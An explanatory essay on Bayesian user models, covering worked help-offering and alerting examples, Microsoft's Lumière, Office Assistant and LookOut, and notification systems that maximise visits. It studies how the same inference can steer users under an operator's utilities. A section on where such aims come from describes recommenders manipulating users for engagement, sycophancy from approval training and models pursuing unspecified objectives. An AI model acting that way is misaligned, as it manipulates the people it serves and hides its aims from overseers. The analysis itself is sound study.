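# Bayesian user models: how the same inference can help or steer a user

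## How a Bayesian user model works, and why its objective is a separate part

A user model is any stored or computed representation of a person that a system uses to choose its behaviour. An online shop's record of past purchases is a user model, and so is a language course's estimate of which words a student has forgotten. A Bayesian user model is a narrower kind, a probability distribution over a person's goals, needs, attention or reactions that the system updates by Bayes' rule as the person acts. Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. Interface researchers took up the idea in the 1990s because people seldom tell software what they want. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) described a Microsoft prototype that inferred from mouse and keyboard activity when someone using Excel needed help.

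Personalisation adapts content or timing to a user model, which can save people a lot of trouble. The model's estimates also show when a person is easiest to distract and which argument is most likely to persuade them. Whether a system uses these estimates to help the user or for another purpose depends on its objective, which is a separate part of the design. Basic probability and decision theory are enough to explain why.

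### From a pause to a probability

Suppose an assistant in a spreadsheet program has to estimate whether the user currently needs help. The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at what the user has just done, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.2 to the user needing help. This probability is the prior, and it might come from experts' judgment or from logs of how often people open the help menu.

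Then some evidence arrives: the user searches through several menus and stops. Suppose such a pause occurs in 60 per cent of the moments when people need help and in 10 per cent of the moments when they do not (people also stop to drink coffee). Bayes' rule gives the revised probability, the posterior:

P(need | pause) = P(pause | need) × P(need) ÷ P(pause)

The vertical bar means "given". A pause can occur with or without a need for help, so P(pause) is 0.6 × 0.2 plus 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.20. The posterior is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6. In 100 moments, the user needs help in 20 and pauses in 12 of those. The user doesn't need help in the other 80 but pauses in 8 of them. The user therefore needs help in 12 of the 20 moments with a pause, which matches the posterior of 0.6.

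If the user doesn't pause, the same arithmetic lowers the probability of need from 0.2 to 0.1. Either way, the posterior becomes the prior for the next observation of the user.

A working system has many more variables than this, and a full table of probabilities for just ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries. A Bayesian network replaces the full table with smaller ones, organized by a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Each node has a small table of its own probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Each missing arrow is an assumption that there is no direct influence.

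In the spreadsheet case, arrows would run from the need for help to pausing and to menu searching, since need produces both. Arrows would also run to need from the difficulty of the task and the user's expertise. Distraction needs an arrow to pausing too. If the user has just picked up the phone, a pause is about equally likely whether or not they need help, so it is no longer evidence of need and the probability stays at 0.2. If the network left out distraction, a pause during a phone call would wrongly raise that probability.

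### From a probability to an action

Nothing in a Bayesian network settles what to do. That takes a utility function, a set of numbers that rate how good each outcome is for a named party. For the spreadsheet user, let a wanted offer of help be worth +10, an unwanted one −8, and silence 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. With p for the probability that the user needs help:

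expected utility of offering = 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

Silence always has a utility of 0, so offering help is better whenever p is above a threshold of 8/18, or about 0.44. Before the pause, the expected utility of an offer was −4.4, so silence was the better choice. After the pause, p is 0.6 and the expected utility is +2.8, so the system offers help.

Eric Horvitz, one of the Lumière researchers, set out the general case a year later in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He assigns a utility to each of four outcomes, since the system may or may not act and the user may or may not have the goal in question. Under his rule, a system should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value "for the user" than not acting. He also shows that changing a utility changes the probability threshold for acting. An unwanted interruption harms a user more when they are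 deep in another task. If that harm rises from 8 to 30 in the spreadsheet example, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the assistant stays silent at the same probability, 0.6, that led it to speak before. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, which lowers the threshold.

Influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed in the 1970s, show probabilities and utilities together. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions, usually rectangles, and utilities, usually diamonds. An arrow into a decision marks something the decision-maker knows when choosing. For the spreadsheet assistant, arrows run from need to pause, from pause to the decision whether to offer help, and from both need and the decision to the utility. No arrow runs from need to the decision, because the system never observes need and has to infer it. Solving the diagram means finding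 the action with the highest expected utility for each possible observation.

### The same inference with someone else's utilities

Now suppose that the operator, the company or person that runs the assistant and sets its instructions, earns something when people take up help, perhaps because the help leads to a paid feature. To the operator, an offer to someone in need is worth 5, and an offer to anyone else is worth -0.5, because it causes mild irritation. The operator's threshold is therefore 0.5/5.5, or 0.09. The prior, the likelihoods and the posterior are unchanged. The table shows the expected utility of making an offer, and silence is always worth 0.

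| What the system has observed | Probability of need | With the user's utilities | With the operator's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | −4.4, stay silent | +0.6, offer |
| A pause after menu searching | 0.6 | +2.8, offer | +2.8, offer |
| No such pause | 0.1 | −6.2, stay silent | +0.05, offer |

An assistant that uses the operator's utilities interrupts every time, even after evidence that the user is doing fine. Measured by the user's utilities, that policy averages −4.4 per occasion, whereas waiting for a pause averages 0.56.

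When the operator's penalty for an unwanted offer is only 0.5, it has no use for the user model. If annoyed customers matter more to the operator and the penalty rises to 2, its threshold becomes 0.29, and the assistant waits for the pause, as the user's version does. An observer could not tell the two versions apart on this evidence, because they differ only when the probability of need is between 0.29 and 0.44.

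So the probabilities describe what the user wants or will do, the utilities define what counts as good, and a designer can replace either one and keep the other. Horvitz's system, LookOut, estimated from the text of an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. He first tried a Bayesian text classifier, then settled on a support vector machine, a different statistical method, which he trained on about 1,000 messages. The rule for acting could stay the same because its input is just a probability.

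The separation between inference and objective predates software. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* ties probabilities to an agent's beliefs and utilities to its desires. When people choose for themselves, both the beliefs and the desires are their own. An assistant's probabilities are about the user, but its utilities can reflect anyone's desires.

In practice, the objective influences the user model, because designers choose which variables to estimate with a purpose in mind. A seller will put more work into modelling willingness to pay than into modelling confusion. The user model and the objective are also cleanly separable only in systems built with separate parts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models often have only an implicit model of the world that outsiders cannot easily access. Such a system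 may still combine something like beliefs with something like an objective, but nobody can inspect it and read off the 5 and the 0.5.

### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

A technology is dual use when the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which the monitoring that protects an AI agent's users also produces records that others with access can use for other purposes. Bayesian user models are dual use in an especially direct way, because the harmful use requires no change to the model.

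Steering, persuasion and manipulation all describe that harmful use or something close to it, but they mean different things. Steering is choosing actions for their effect on the user's beliefs, choices or attention, to serve an aim the user does not share. Persuasion is changing a belief or choice by communication, whether or not the change serves the person. Manipulation is steering that is hidden from the person or exploits a weakness in their judgment. A doctor who talks a willing patient out of smoking persuades without steering. A salesman who openly argues for a more expensive car than the customer came for is steering by persuasion, and he starts to manipulate if he invents a rival buyer.

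The line between persuasion and manipulation is disputed. One influential view holds that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises the objection that people also call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, even though these are hard to miss. Other accounts define manipulation as trickery or as pressure, and some philosophers doubt that any single definition will work. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects both the hidden-influence and trickery accounts.

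Carroll and colleagues list four things that a definition of manipulation by AI might include: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. They use covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion, since people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them. They concede that covertness is hard to measure, because few people understand how a recommender system works, and asking someone whether a system influenced them can itself prompt a yes. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) define a manipulative system as one that covertly steers someone toward an objective the person cannot see.

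The definition above covers both guilt trips and concealed motives because it uses "or". It leaves out well-meant trickery, which some writers would include. Carroll and colleagues mention changing the default on organ-donor forms, which alters how many people register because most people leave defaults alone.

User models make the dispute practical. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. A system that had learned which patients respond to which wording could pick the effective one every time without stating a falsehood. It would make the same inference about the patient whatever its goal. If the patient would endorse that goal, choosing the wording this way is arguably just good bedside manner. If the goal is to raise the hospital's surgical income, it is manipulation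 on the definition above, because it exploits a known weakness in how people judge risk.

### Where an aim the user does not share comes from

An assistant has its own aim, in the sense used here, whenever it pursues an objective that is not the user's. The most obvious source of such an aim is the operator, who may write the utilities directly, as in the spreadsheet example, or tell a chatbot in ordinary language to promote a product.

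A flawed training signal can also lead a system to steer users, even if nobody intends harm. Developers train many systems on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as clicks, watch time or users' approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommender scored on engagement. It might do best by drawing people into a long series they would rather abandon, because they are reluctant to waste the hours already spent. Training on approval can likewise reward a chatbot for agreeing with its users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Smith and colleagues note that the source of the influence is especially hard for users to recognise in such cases, because there is no malicious instruction to find.

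Finally, the model may come to pursue an objective that neither the operator's instructions nor the training signal specifies. This source of an objective is the hardest to establish, because no document records the objective and a single odd answer is weak evidence. To distinguish pursuit from accident, Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about minds or moral status, and they acknowledge that researchers do not agree on what such an understanding requires.

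The remedy for a bad objective depends on where the objective came from. If it came from an operator's instruction, the operator can change the instruction, and a law or contract can require the operator to. If it came from a flawed training signal, the model needs different training. If it arose inside the model, it has to be detected before anyone can correct it.

### Four questions for any system

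To tell whether a system helps or steers a user, we can ask what it infers, whose utility it maximises, whether it relies on changing the user, and what the user can see and adjust. In the spreadsheet example, both assistants infer the probability that the user needs help, but they differ in whose utilities they use.

The question of whether a system relies on changing the user can be stated formally. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses influence diagrams to predict what a trained system will try to affect. If a path of arrows runs from the system's decision through some variable to the system's utility, the system can have an "instrumental control incentive" on that variable, meaning that influencing it can be a means of scoring higher. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the idea more plainly as having both the ability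 and a motive.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by shifting opinions, for instance towards strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. They change the objective to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system then no longer gains by shifting opinions, but it still has a reason to show people what they like. The model has to predict clicks for the user as they were before the recommendations, or the incentive to shift opinions returns.

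The test shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and it requires knowing which arrows to draw. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system may also fail to act on an incentive because it lacks data or training.

The test is still revealing for the spreadsheet assistant. Within one decision, the offer does not affect whether the user needs help, so there is no causal path through need. Over many sessions there is one, because help affects how well people learn the program, and their competence affects how often they need help again. The operator, who earns 5 from each offer to someone in need, gains from users who never learn. The version with the user's utilities also scores higher with such users if it adds those utilities up over months, because a wanted offer scores +10 and managing without help scores 0. Those numbers were meant to serve the user, but they don't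 count needing help as a disadvantage. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that longer planning horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate.

Users can be allowed to see and adjust at least two parts of the system, the estimate and the objective. LookOut gave them a good deal of access to both. Resting the cursor on its icon brought up a summary of what the system proposed to do, and users could set the utilities themselves or simply choose the thresholds for asking and for acting. Control over the threshold matters a lot, because a user who moves it from 0.09 to 0.44 has in effect replaced the operator's utilities with their own for that decision. Seeing only the estimate helps much less, because after the pause it would be 0.6 in both spreadsheet assistants and the user could not tell which one was running.

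## Lumière and the Office Assistant: inferring when a spreadsheet user needs help

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 and built a real assistant much like the invented one for the spreadsheet user. The team showed a prototype for Excel to the Office division in January 1994. In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of it as the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as Clippy.

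Getting help from software was hard at the time. *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries*, a 1998 paper by Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), mentions Excel users who could not find help with formatting "a graph" because the help index recognised only the word "chart". Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office in those years, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown* that people got things done by finding the colleague down the hall who knew the program best. Some customers wrote in asking for features that Office already had. Microsoft wanted to build software that could do what that colleague did, and a good colleague not only answers questions but also watches you work and notices when you are stuck.

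### Experts in another room

The Lumière researchers first tested whether a person could infer when a user needed help. Working with psychologists from Microsoft's usability laboratory, they gave people of varying skill a set of tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would track their activity and occasionally guess how best to help. The help system was really a human expert in a separate, soundproofed room, a design known as a Wizard of Oz study. The expert, who did not know what the tasks were, watched the user's screen, including the mouse and the typing, and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor next to the user. The researchers videotaped both users and experts thinking aloud.

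Horvitz and colleagues report that the experts could work out what users were trying to do, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure about the user's goal and about whether particular help was worth giving. Sometimes they suddenly understood after a period of confusion. The researchers took these difficulties as a sign of how hard the job would be to automate.

Users examined wrong advice carefully and often took it seriously, even though they knew that the system was experimental. Many got distracted and began to try the features it named. The expert, watching the screen, saw them using those features, took this as confirmation of the original guess, and sent more advice along the same lines. Users could end up working on the wrong problem, with the expert growing more confident as they continued.

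A Bayesian system can make the same mistake. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an expert gives a probability of 0.3 to the user wanting to reformat a chart. Of the people who want that, 60 per cent would soon open the chart menu unprompted, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. When the user opens the menu, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.72. Now suppose the expert has just recommended the chart menu, and that 70 per cent of people open it after such advice whatever they were trying to do. Opening the menu is then no evidence of what the user wants, and the probability should stay at 0.3. To account for this, a Bayesian network needs an arrow from the advice to the user's next action. Horvitz and colleagues describe an influence diagram in which earlier help affects the user's competence, but they mention no arrow from recent advice to what the user does next.

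The Lumière paper gives no figures for how many people took part or how often the advice misled them, so the size of the effect is unknown. People in a laboratory may also be more willing to follow advice than people at their own desks. Still, the experts were trying to help and had nothing to gain from diverting anyone. The diversion happened because people tend to follow suggestions on a screen, and an operator who wanted them to try a particular feature could rely on the same tendency.

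With practice the experts got better at avoiding the problem. They became more reluctant to give advice, broke it into small steps, and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). The conditional phrasing also lets users see what the expert has assumed, so a user who is not trying to do x can ignore the rest, though the researchers do not spell out this advantage.

### Turning clicks into evidence

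The recordings also showed which clues the experts used. People who were searching for something opened several menus in a row, scrolled through text or clicked on parts of the screen that did nothing. Others selected an object and lingered on it, or stopped suddenly after a burst of activity. Other clues were undoing a command, closing a dialog box soon after opening it, and using a long sequence of commands where a shortcut existed. The experts also drew on the document's content and structure, but the first systems mostly ignored these because interpreting them takes a lot of commonsense knowledge.

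None of these clues means much alone. In *Intelligent user assistance facility*, a patent Microsoft applied for in 1996, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues describe someone who has to update a bar chart and has never changed one before. The person double-clicks the chart and then pauses. Together, these actions suggest that the person does not know what to do next.

Excel did not report anything like "the user is searching". The developers had to make a special version that reported when a menu or dialog box opened and when the user selected a cell or chart, and even then the researchers had to adapt their variables to the events they could get. To bridge the gap they wrote the Lumière Events Language, which combines small events into larger ones. Its building blocks include:

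- Rate, the number of times an event occurs within a given number of seconds or commands
- Seq, a set of events in a particular order within a given time
- TightSeq, the same but with no other events in between
- Dwell, a period of at least a given number of seconds in which the user does nothing

A designer could use Lumière's event language to define "paused after scrolling", or composite events such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The language could also lengthen or shorten time spans according to how quickly each person usually issued commands, since a pause that is normal for a slow worker might be a sign of trouble in a fast one.

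Evidence about what someone needs also weakens with time, so a menu search from ten minutes ago is weak evidence of what the person wants now. The researchers tried networks that represent the user's goal at each moment and link each moment to the next, but these are complicated to build and compute. For the prototype, they used a simpler method that infers only the present goal and gives each observation less weight as it ages. For each observation, experts could set a horizon, which is how long it keeps its full weight, and a rate of decay after that. The rate could be a half-life measured in user actions.

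In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a fresh pause raises the probability that the user needs help from 0.2 to 0.6. As the pause ages, the method moves its likelihoods towards the values they would have if the user had not paused. With no horizon and a half-life of ten actions, the probability returns to 0.2 after ten more actions. After twenty it is about 0.14, and it continues to fall towards 0.1, the value for a user who has not paused.

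### Forty problems and six hundred words

The network in the Lumière/Excel prototype covered about 40 problems across much of Excel. It computed a probability for each from the stream of events and the state of the spreadsheet, such as whether it contained a chart. Users could also type questions in their own words, and a second Bayesian model, which recognised about 600 terms, analysed them.

Heckerman and Horvitz explain how the second model worked. Usability specialists listed the words that people with each problem tend to use, and estimated how likely each word was to appear in a question. The model assumes that the user has one problem at a time, ignores word order and unfamiliar words, and treats the words as independent of each other once the problem is known. These assumptions throw away a lot of meaning, but they make the calculation simple:

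P(problem | question) ∝ P(problem) × ∏ P(w | problem) × ∏ [1 − P(v | problem)]

Here ∝ means "is proportional to" and ∏ means "multiply together". The letter w stands for each known word in the question and v for each known word missing from it. If "graph" has a probability of 0.5 in questions about formatting charts and 0.01 in questions about printing, its appearance multiplies the odds of charts over printing by 50. The specialists had to estimate probabilities only for words they had linked to a problem. Every other word got a small default, which the researchers call a leak probability. If the default were zero, a single unexpected word would rule out the correct problem.

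The researchers refined the system after it gave wrong answers in testing. Someone who asks about "a chart" probably wants to make one, whereas someone who asks about "my chart" already has one, so they used articles and possessives as evidence. Advice on creating charts then no longer ranked highest when people wanted to change one. The researchers also grouped words that people use interchangeably in this setting, such as "delete", "erase" and "get rid of".

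This part of Lumière was released first, as the Answer Wizard in Office 95. The model for Word had over 1,000 topics, 5,000 terms and 145,000 links between them, and a full-time specialist could complete about 40 topics a week. In internal tests, the team required a good answer among the top five for at least 99 per cent of a standard set of questions. In user studies, where people could rephrase a question up to three times, the system gave a good answer among the top five for about 75 per cent of questions. Heckerman and Horvitz attribute many of the failures to people typing a single vague word. The 75 per cent is the firmest performance figure for any part of the system, but it covers only people who had asked for help.

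When a user typed a question, the Excel prototype combined the probabilities inferred from the question with those inferred from the user's recent actions, using a weighted multiplication. Recent work with a chart could therefore help the system interpret a vague question.

### When to interrupt

A user who needs help may not want it at that moment, so Lumière/Excel separately estimated the probability that the user would welcome it. When this probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the suggested topics. In one demonstration, the window appeared after someone searched through several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused.

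The user set the threshold. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's history of the work, describes a "volume control" that always appeared with such advice and had a slider users could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more". The window did not take over the keyboard, and if the user ignored it, it disappeared after a short apology. The system did not offer unprompted help again until the topics it rated most likely changed. This rule would also have given some protection against the experts' mistake, because the system would not keep repeating a suggestion even if trying the suggested feature raised the probability of the same topic.

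The prototype also kept a record of the user's competence. Users could choose their level of experience from a menu, and the system updated its estimates when they completed certain tasks or spent time on certain help topics. It saved this profile between sessions in the operating system's registry. Expertise affects how to interpret the other evidence, because a pause while making a chart is less likely to mean that someone is stuck if they have made dozens of charts before.

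Lumière could also advise users without interrupting them, by waiting until the end of a session. It counted how often the probability of each problem passed a set level during the session without the user reading the relevant help, and then recommended help topics.

### What the Office Assistant left out

Many people assume that the Office Assistant tested the Lumière idea on millions of users and that the idea failed. An article in the Los Angeles Times from that period described the latest version of Office as offering help based on past experience and mouse movements, which sounds a lot like the prototype. The product that shipped in Office 97 was much more limited. Horvitz and colleagues list the differences:

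| | Lumière/Excel prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A small set of simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Interpreted together with recent actions | Interpreted from the words alone |
| Competence | A profile that lasts between sessions | No profile and no reasoning about competence |
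| When users see the Bayesian results | On request, or when the probability passes their threshold | Only on request |

Horvitz writes that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that made the Office Assistant appear with tips. The Assistant did not use the likelihood that someone needed help, or the expected utility of offering it, to decide when to appear. When Horvitz and his colleagues heard about the plan, they worried that it would distract people.

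The best-known rule was in Word. If someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant showed a message saying they seemed to be writing a letter and offering to help. Sinofsky calls this "the mistake" and adds that anyone who accepted got a complicated wizard whose options mostly went unused. The person almost certainly was writing a letter, but the rule didn't estimate whether they needed help with it. Lumière's profile could have recorded that this person wrote letters without difficulty.

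Sinofsky and the researcher who contributed the Bayesian technology disagree about why the product fell short. Sinofsky says that deciding when to step in was the hardest part and that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make. The researcher later told a magazine that the product fell short because Office had not used enough of the Bayesian technology. This hurt Sinofsky, who considered the product as much the researchers' work as the product team's.

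The 1998 paper is better evidence of what the product contained than a memoir written many years later, because its list is specific and its authors had worked closely with the Office team. Sinofsky has a point, though, about whether the complete system would have worked. Even the human experts struggled to judge when to help, and the paper gives no figures on how often users welcomed the prototype's unprompted offers. The Assistant's unpopularity does not settle that question, partly because many people disliked the character itself. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) presented it as a sequel to Microsoft Bob, a 1995 product with animated helpers that had been almost universally derided. The character also delivered ordinary messages that did not involve inference, such as the prompt to save a file.

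### LookOut: act, ask or stay silent

Horvitz's next system, LookOut, did use its estimate of what the user wanted to decide whether to act. It worked on top of Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program. LookOut estimated whether the reader of an email wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment. In slides for a course on interaction design, Mutlu still calls the 1999 paper about LookOut the foundational framework for proactive systems.

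Horvitz's rule for acting reduces to a short formula. Let C be what the user loses when the system acts unnecessarily, compared with doing nothing, and B what they gain when it acts and they wanted it to. Acting and doing nothing have equal expected utility when the probability of the goal is

p* = C ÷ (C + B)

With the spreadsheet example's losses of 8 and gains of 10, the formula again gives 8/18, or 0.44. It also works backwards, so someone who sets a threshold of 0.9, whether in LookOut or with Lumière's volume control, has implied that an unnecessary interruption is nine times as bad as a useful one is good. Most people would find it easier to move a slider than to assign a number to how much an interruption annoys them.

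LookOut had another option, which was to ask. A question is usually less useful than simply doing the right thing, but it does less damage when the guess is wrong. Suppose asking is worth +6 if the user wants to schedule something and −1 if they do not, while acting is worth +10 and −8. The expected utilities are then:

- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 7p − 1
- acting: 18p − 8

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 1/7 (about 0.14), and acting is better than asking when p is above 7/11 (about 0.64). At p = 0.6, the simpler assistant would have acted, but this one asks first.

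If the user is concentrating on something else, the penalty for an unwanted question might be 5 instead of 1. Asking is then not the best option at any probability, so the system again uses a single threshold of 0.44. On a larger screen, a calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at, which reduces the penalty for an unnecessary action and lowers the threshold for acting.

LookOut also had to decide when to offer help. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help with scheduling when a message was longer, up to a point where the delay levelled off, and LookOut timed its offers to match. If it asked a question and got no answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The higher the probability that the user wanted the service, the longer it waited for an answer.

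### Whom the estimates served

Lumière inferred what the user was trying to do, how competent they were and whether they would welcome help. The patent also covers evidence from gaze, gestures and speech. LookOut inferred only one goal and the right time to offer help with it.

The stated objective of both research systems was to maximize the user's expected utility. Microsoft also had a commercial interest. Sinofsky describes growing dissatisfaction with Office as a threat to a business that depended on persuading existing customers to upgrade. That interest mostly matched the user's, since Microsoft wanted people to find the program easier to use. It is less clear that the Assistant's pop-up rules served the user, because they encoded the product team's judgment about what was worth an interruption and did not calculate how much an interruption would disrupt the user.

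The systems were meant to change their users in one respect, by teaching them. Lumière recommended reading at the end of a session to make people more competent. Little in its design would have led it to keep people dependent on its help, because experts set most of its probabilities by hand, it inferred only the user's present needs, and it did not plan across sessions or train on how often people accepted its offers.

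LookOut did learn from its users, so it again raises the risk of treating the effects of a system's own suggestions as evidence. Horvitz's description of the timing model suggests that it had some protection against this. To learn how long a person liked to read before scheduling, the model stored cases in which the person had started the scheduling themselves. A system that also counted the cases it had prompted could infer that people like help whenever it offers it.

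Lumière showed users its list of likely topics in order of probability and let them state their skill level. Horvitz and colleagues do not describe any way for users to read or correct the stored competence profile. Users had the most control over interruptions, which they could adjust with a slider in the Excel prototype and with thresholds in LookOut. Office 97 had settings for the Assistant, including a way to turn it off. But users had no threshold to adjust, because the rules that made the Assistant pop up did not estimate whether a user needed help.

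## Predicting attention: alerts that spare the user and notifications that bring the user back

Lumière and LookOut interrupted people to offer help. In 1999 Horvitz applied the same decision theory to email and messages from other programs, which also interrupt people. In the 1999 paper *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) call human attention "the most valuable and scarcest commodity in human-computer interaction" and propose an "attention manager" that would pass on an alert only when the news was worth the disruption. Social networks and a language-learning app have since built systems that also predict how people will respond to an alert, but to get people to use the app more.

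### Estimating what someone is doing

The researchers built a Bayesian network around a variable for the user's focus of attention, with states such as focused writing, browsing documents, a meeting in the office, listening to a presentation, private time and travel. This variable depends directly on the user's appointments, the time of day and how close deadlines are. Sound in the office is evidence of activity or conversation. The program in the foreground and the user's mouse and keyboard actions, which the system collects with Lumière's event monitor, show what the user is doing at the computer.

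A calendar entry for two o'clock makes it likely that the user is in a meeting, but steady typing in a word processor at five past two makes that much less likely. A fuller version of the network links the user's state in each period to their state in the next, since someone who was in a meeting a minute ago is probably still there.

### What an alert costs and what it saves

The cost of an alert depends on its form as well as its timing. A box that covers the text someone is reading and stays until they click it away costs more than one that appears briefly and vanishes. The designers assign a cost to each form of alert in each state of attention, and the system averages these costs according to how probable each state is:

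expected cost of alerting = Σ cost(alert, focus) × P(focus | evidence)

The Σ means "add up over every state of attention". Suppose an alert has a cost of 9 while the user is writing and 1 while they are browsing (these numbers are also invented). If writing and browsing are equally likely, the expected cost is 5.

An alert is worth something because the user would otherwise see the news later. In its general form, the paper's expected cost of delayed action is the best result the user can expect by acting at once, minus the best they can expect by acting at a later time t:

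max Σ u(action, state, now) × P(state | evidence) − max Σ u(action, state, t) × P(state | evidence)

Here u is the user's utility, and "max" picks the action with the highest expected utility. A user who reads about a three o'clock meeting at noon can prepare for it, go unprepared or cancel, but if they read about it at four, they can only apologise.

Working out every possible action for every email is impractical, so the researchers sort messages into classes of urgency and give each class a constant rate of loss per minute of delay. Averaging these rates gives the message's expected criticality:

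expected criticality = Σ loss per minute(class) × P(class | message)

Suppose a message has a 0.2 probability of being urgent. Each minute of delay loses the user 0.4 units of utility if the message is urgent and 0.025 if it isn't. Its expected criticality is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1 units a minute.

People also check their email unprompted, so an alert saves only the time between now and the moment they would have looked anyway. The attention network estimates this interval as well, because it depends on what the user is doing. The paper writes the value of an alert as a difference between two expected losses, both measured from the message's arrival. The arrival time cancels out, which leaves:

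value of alerting = expected criticality × expected time until the user would look anyway

net value = value of alerting − expected cost of alerting

The system should send the alert only if its value exceeds its cost. If the user would not look for another 30 minutes, the alert in the example is worth 3, which is less than the cost of 5, so the system waits. If new evidence lowers the probability that the user is writing to 0.1, the cost falls to 1.8 and the system sends the alert. For someone who would check within five minutes, the alert is worth only 0.5, and the system should not send it even while they are browsing.

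Grouping messages can also make an alert worthwhile. If three messages are worth 0.8 each and an alert for one message causes a disruption of 1, none of them justifies its own alert. A single alert for all three that causes a disruption of 1.5 has a net value of 0.9. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up the values can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive one after another are often about the same thing.

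### Priorities

The rule requires an estimate of each message's criticality. To estimate it, the researchers built a family of prototypes called Priorities, which worked with Microsoft Outlook. Like LookOut, Priorities used a support vector machine and converted its scores into probabilities. The clues included whether the sender was one person or a mailing list, the sender's place in the organisation relative to the reader, phrases such as "as soon as possible", and verbs in the future tense. Marketing phrases such as "Limited offer" suggested junk mail.

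The team trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages, divided roughly equally between high and low priority. In one validation study, an author of the paper scored 200 emails from three days by hand, from 1 (least critical) to 100 (most critical). These scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's estimates. That is impressive, but the only judge had helped design the system, and other people may judge urgency differently.

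Many people at Microsoft tried an early version of Priorities. The system could list email by criticality, play different sounds for different levels of urgency, and forward important messages to a phone or pager when the user was away. The complete rule, with the attention network and the net value calculation, ran in a separate testbed called Priorities-Attend. The paper gives accuracy figures for criticality but not for the attention estimates, and it does not report whether people worked better with the alerts.

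The harm of interruption is also hard to measure. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites later research on phones. In a one-week study of 15 users, more notifications went with more negative emotions. This is weak evidence of harm, because the group was small and a stressful day may bring more messages. A larger study collected close to 200 million notifications from more than 40,000 people, along with their opinions of them. Neither finding gives a separate value for the harm in each state of attention, which the 1999 formula needs.

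### The same timing with the operator's utilities

Suppose a social app has the attention network's estimates and its operator earns 10 from each visit. The user opens a notification with probability 0.05 while writing and 0.40 while browsing, and annoying the user costs the operator 1 per notification. The operator's expected net value per notification is therefore 10 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.5 while the user writes and 10 × 0.40 − 1 = +3 while the user browses.

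The user again loses 9 from an alert while writing and 1 while browsing. They gain 3 from getting a useful message now, and nothing from an empty one, such as a reminder that the app has new posts.

| The user is | The message is | Net value to the user | Net value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Useful | −6, hold | −0.5, hold |
| Writing | Empty | −9, hold | −0.5, hold |
| Browsing | Useful | +2, send | +3, send |
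| Browsing | Empty | −1, hold | +3, send |

Under both rules, the app holds back every message while the user writes and sends the useful message while the user browses. The rules differ only on the empty message, which the app sends under the operator's rule even though it leaves the user worse off. As in the spreadsheet example, the inference is the same under both rules.

The rules also differ in how cautious they are when the system is unsure what the user is doing. For a useful message, the user's rule allows an alert only if the probability that the user is writing is below 0.25. The operator's rule allows one until that probability reaches about 0.86, because the operator's loss from interrupting a writer is only 0.5. Someone who has silenced their phone to finish an essay would notice the difference, as would anyone whose activity the system often misjudges.

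### Systems that maximise visits

Yuan and colleagues describe a LinkedIn system from 2019 that follows the operator's rule fairly closely. It does not infer attention. It predicts the chance that a member will visit the app within a set time, such as four hours, with and without a notification, and takes the difference:

ΔF = P(visit | send) − P(visit | don't send)

Like the 1999 formula, LinkedIn's ΔF compares sending an alert with what the person would do without one. The 1999 formula multiplies the message's criticality by the time the alert saves, so an alert about a message with no criticality has no value, however long the user has been away. ΔF counts the visit itself, and under LinkedIn's model it grows the longer a member stays away.

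The team estimated these chances with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before an event such as a heart attack. Here the event is the member's next visit. The method suits notifications because a second one often goes out before the member has responded to the first, which leaves the true waiting time unknown. The fitted curve implies that the longer a member has been away, the less likely they are to return unprompted in the next few hours.

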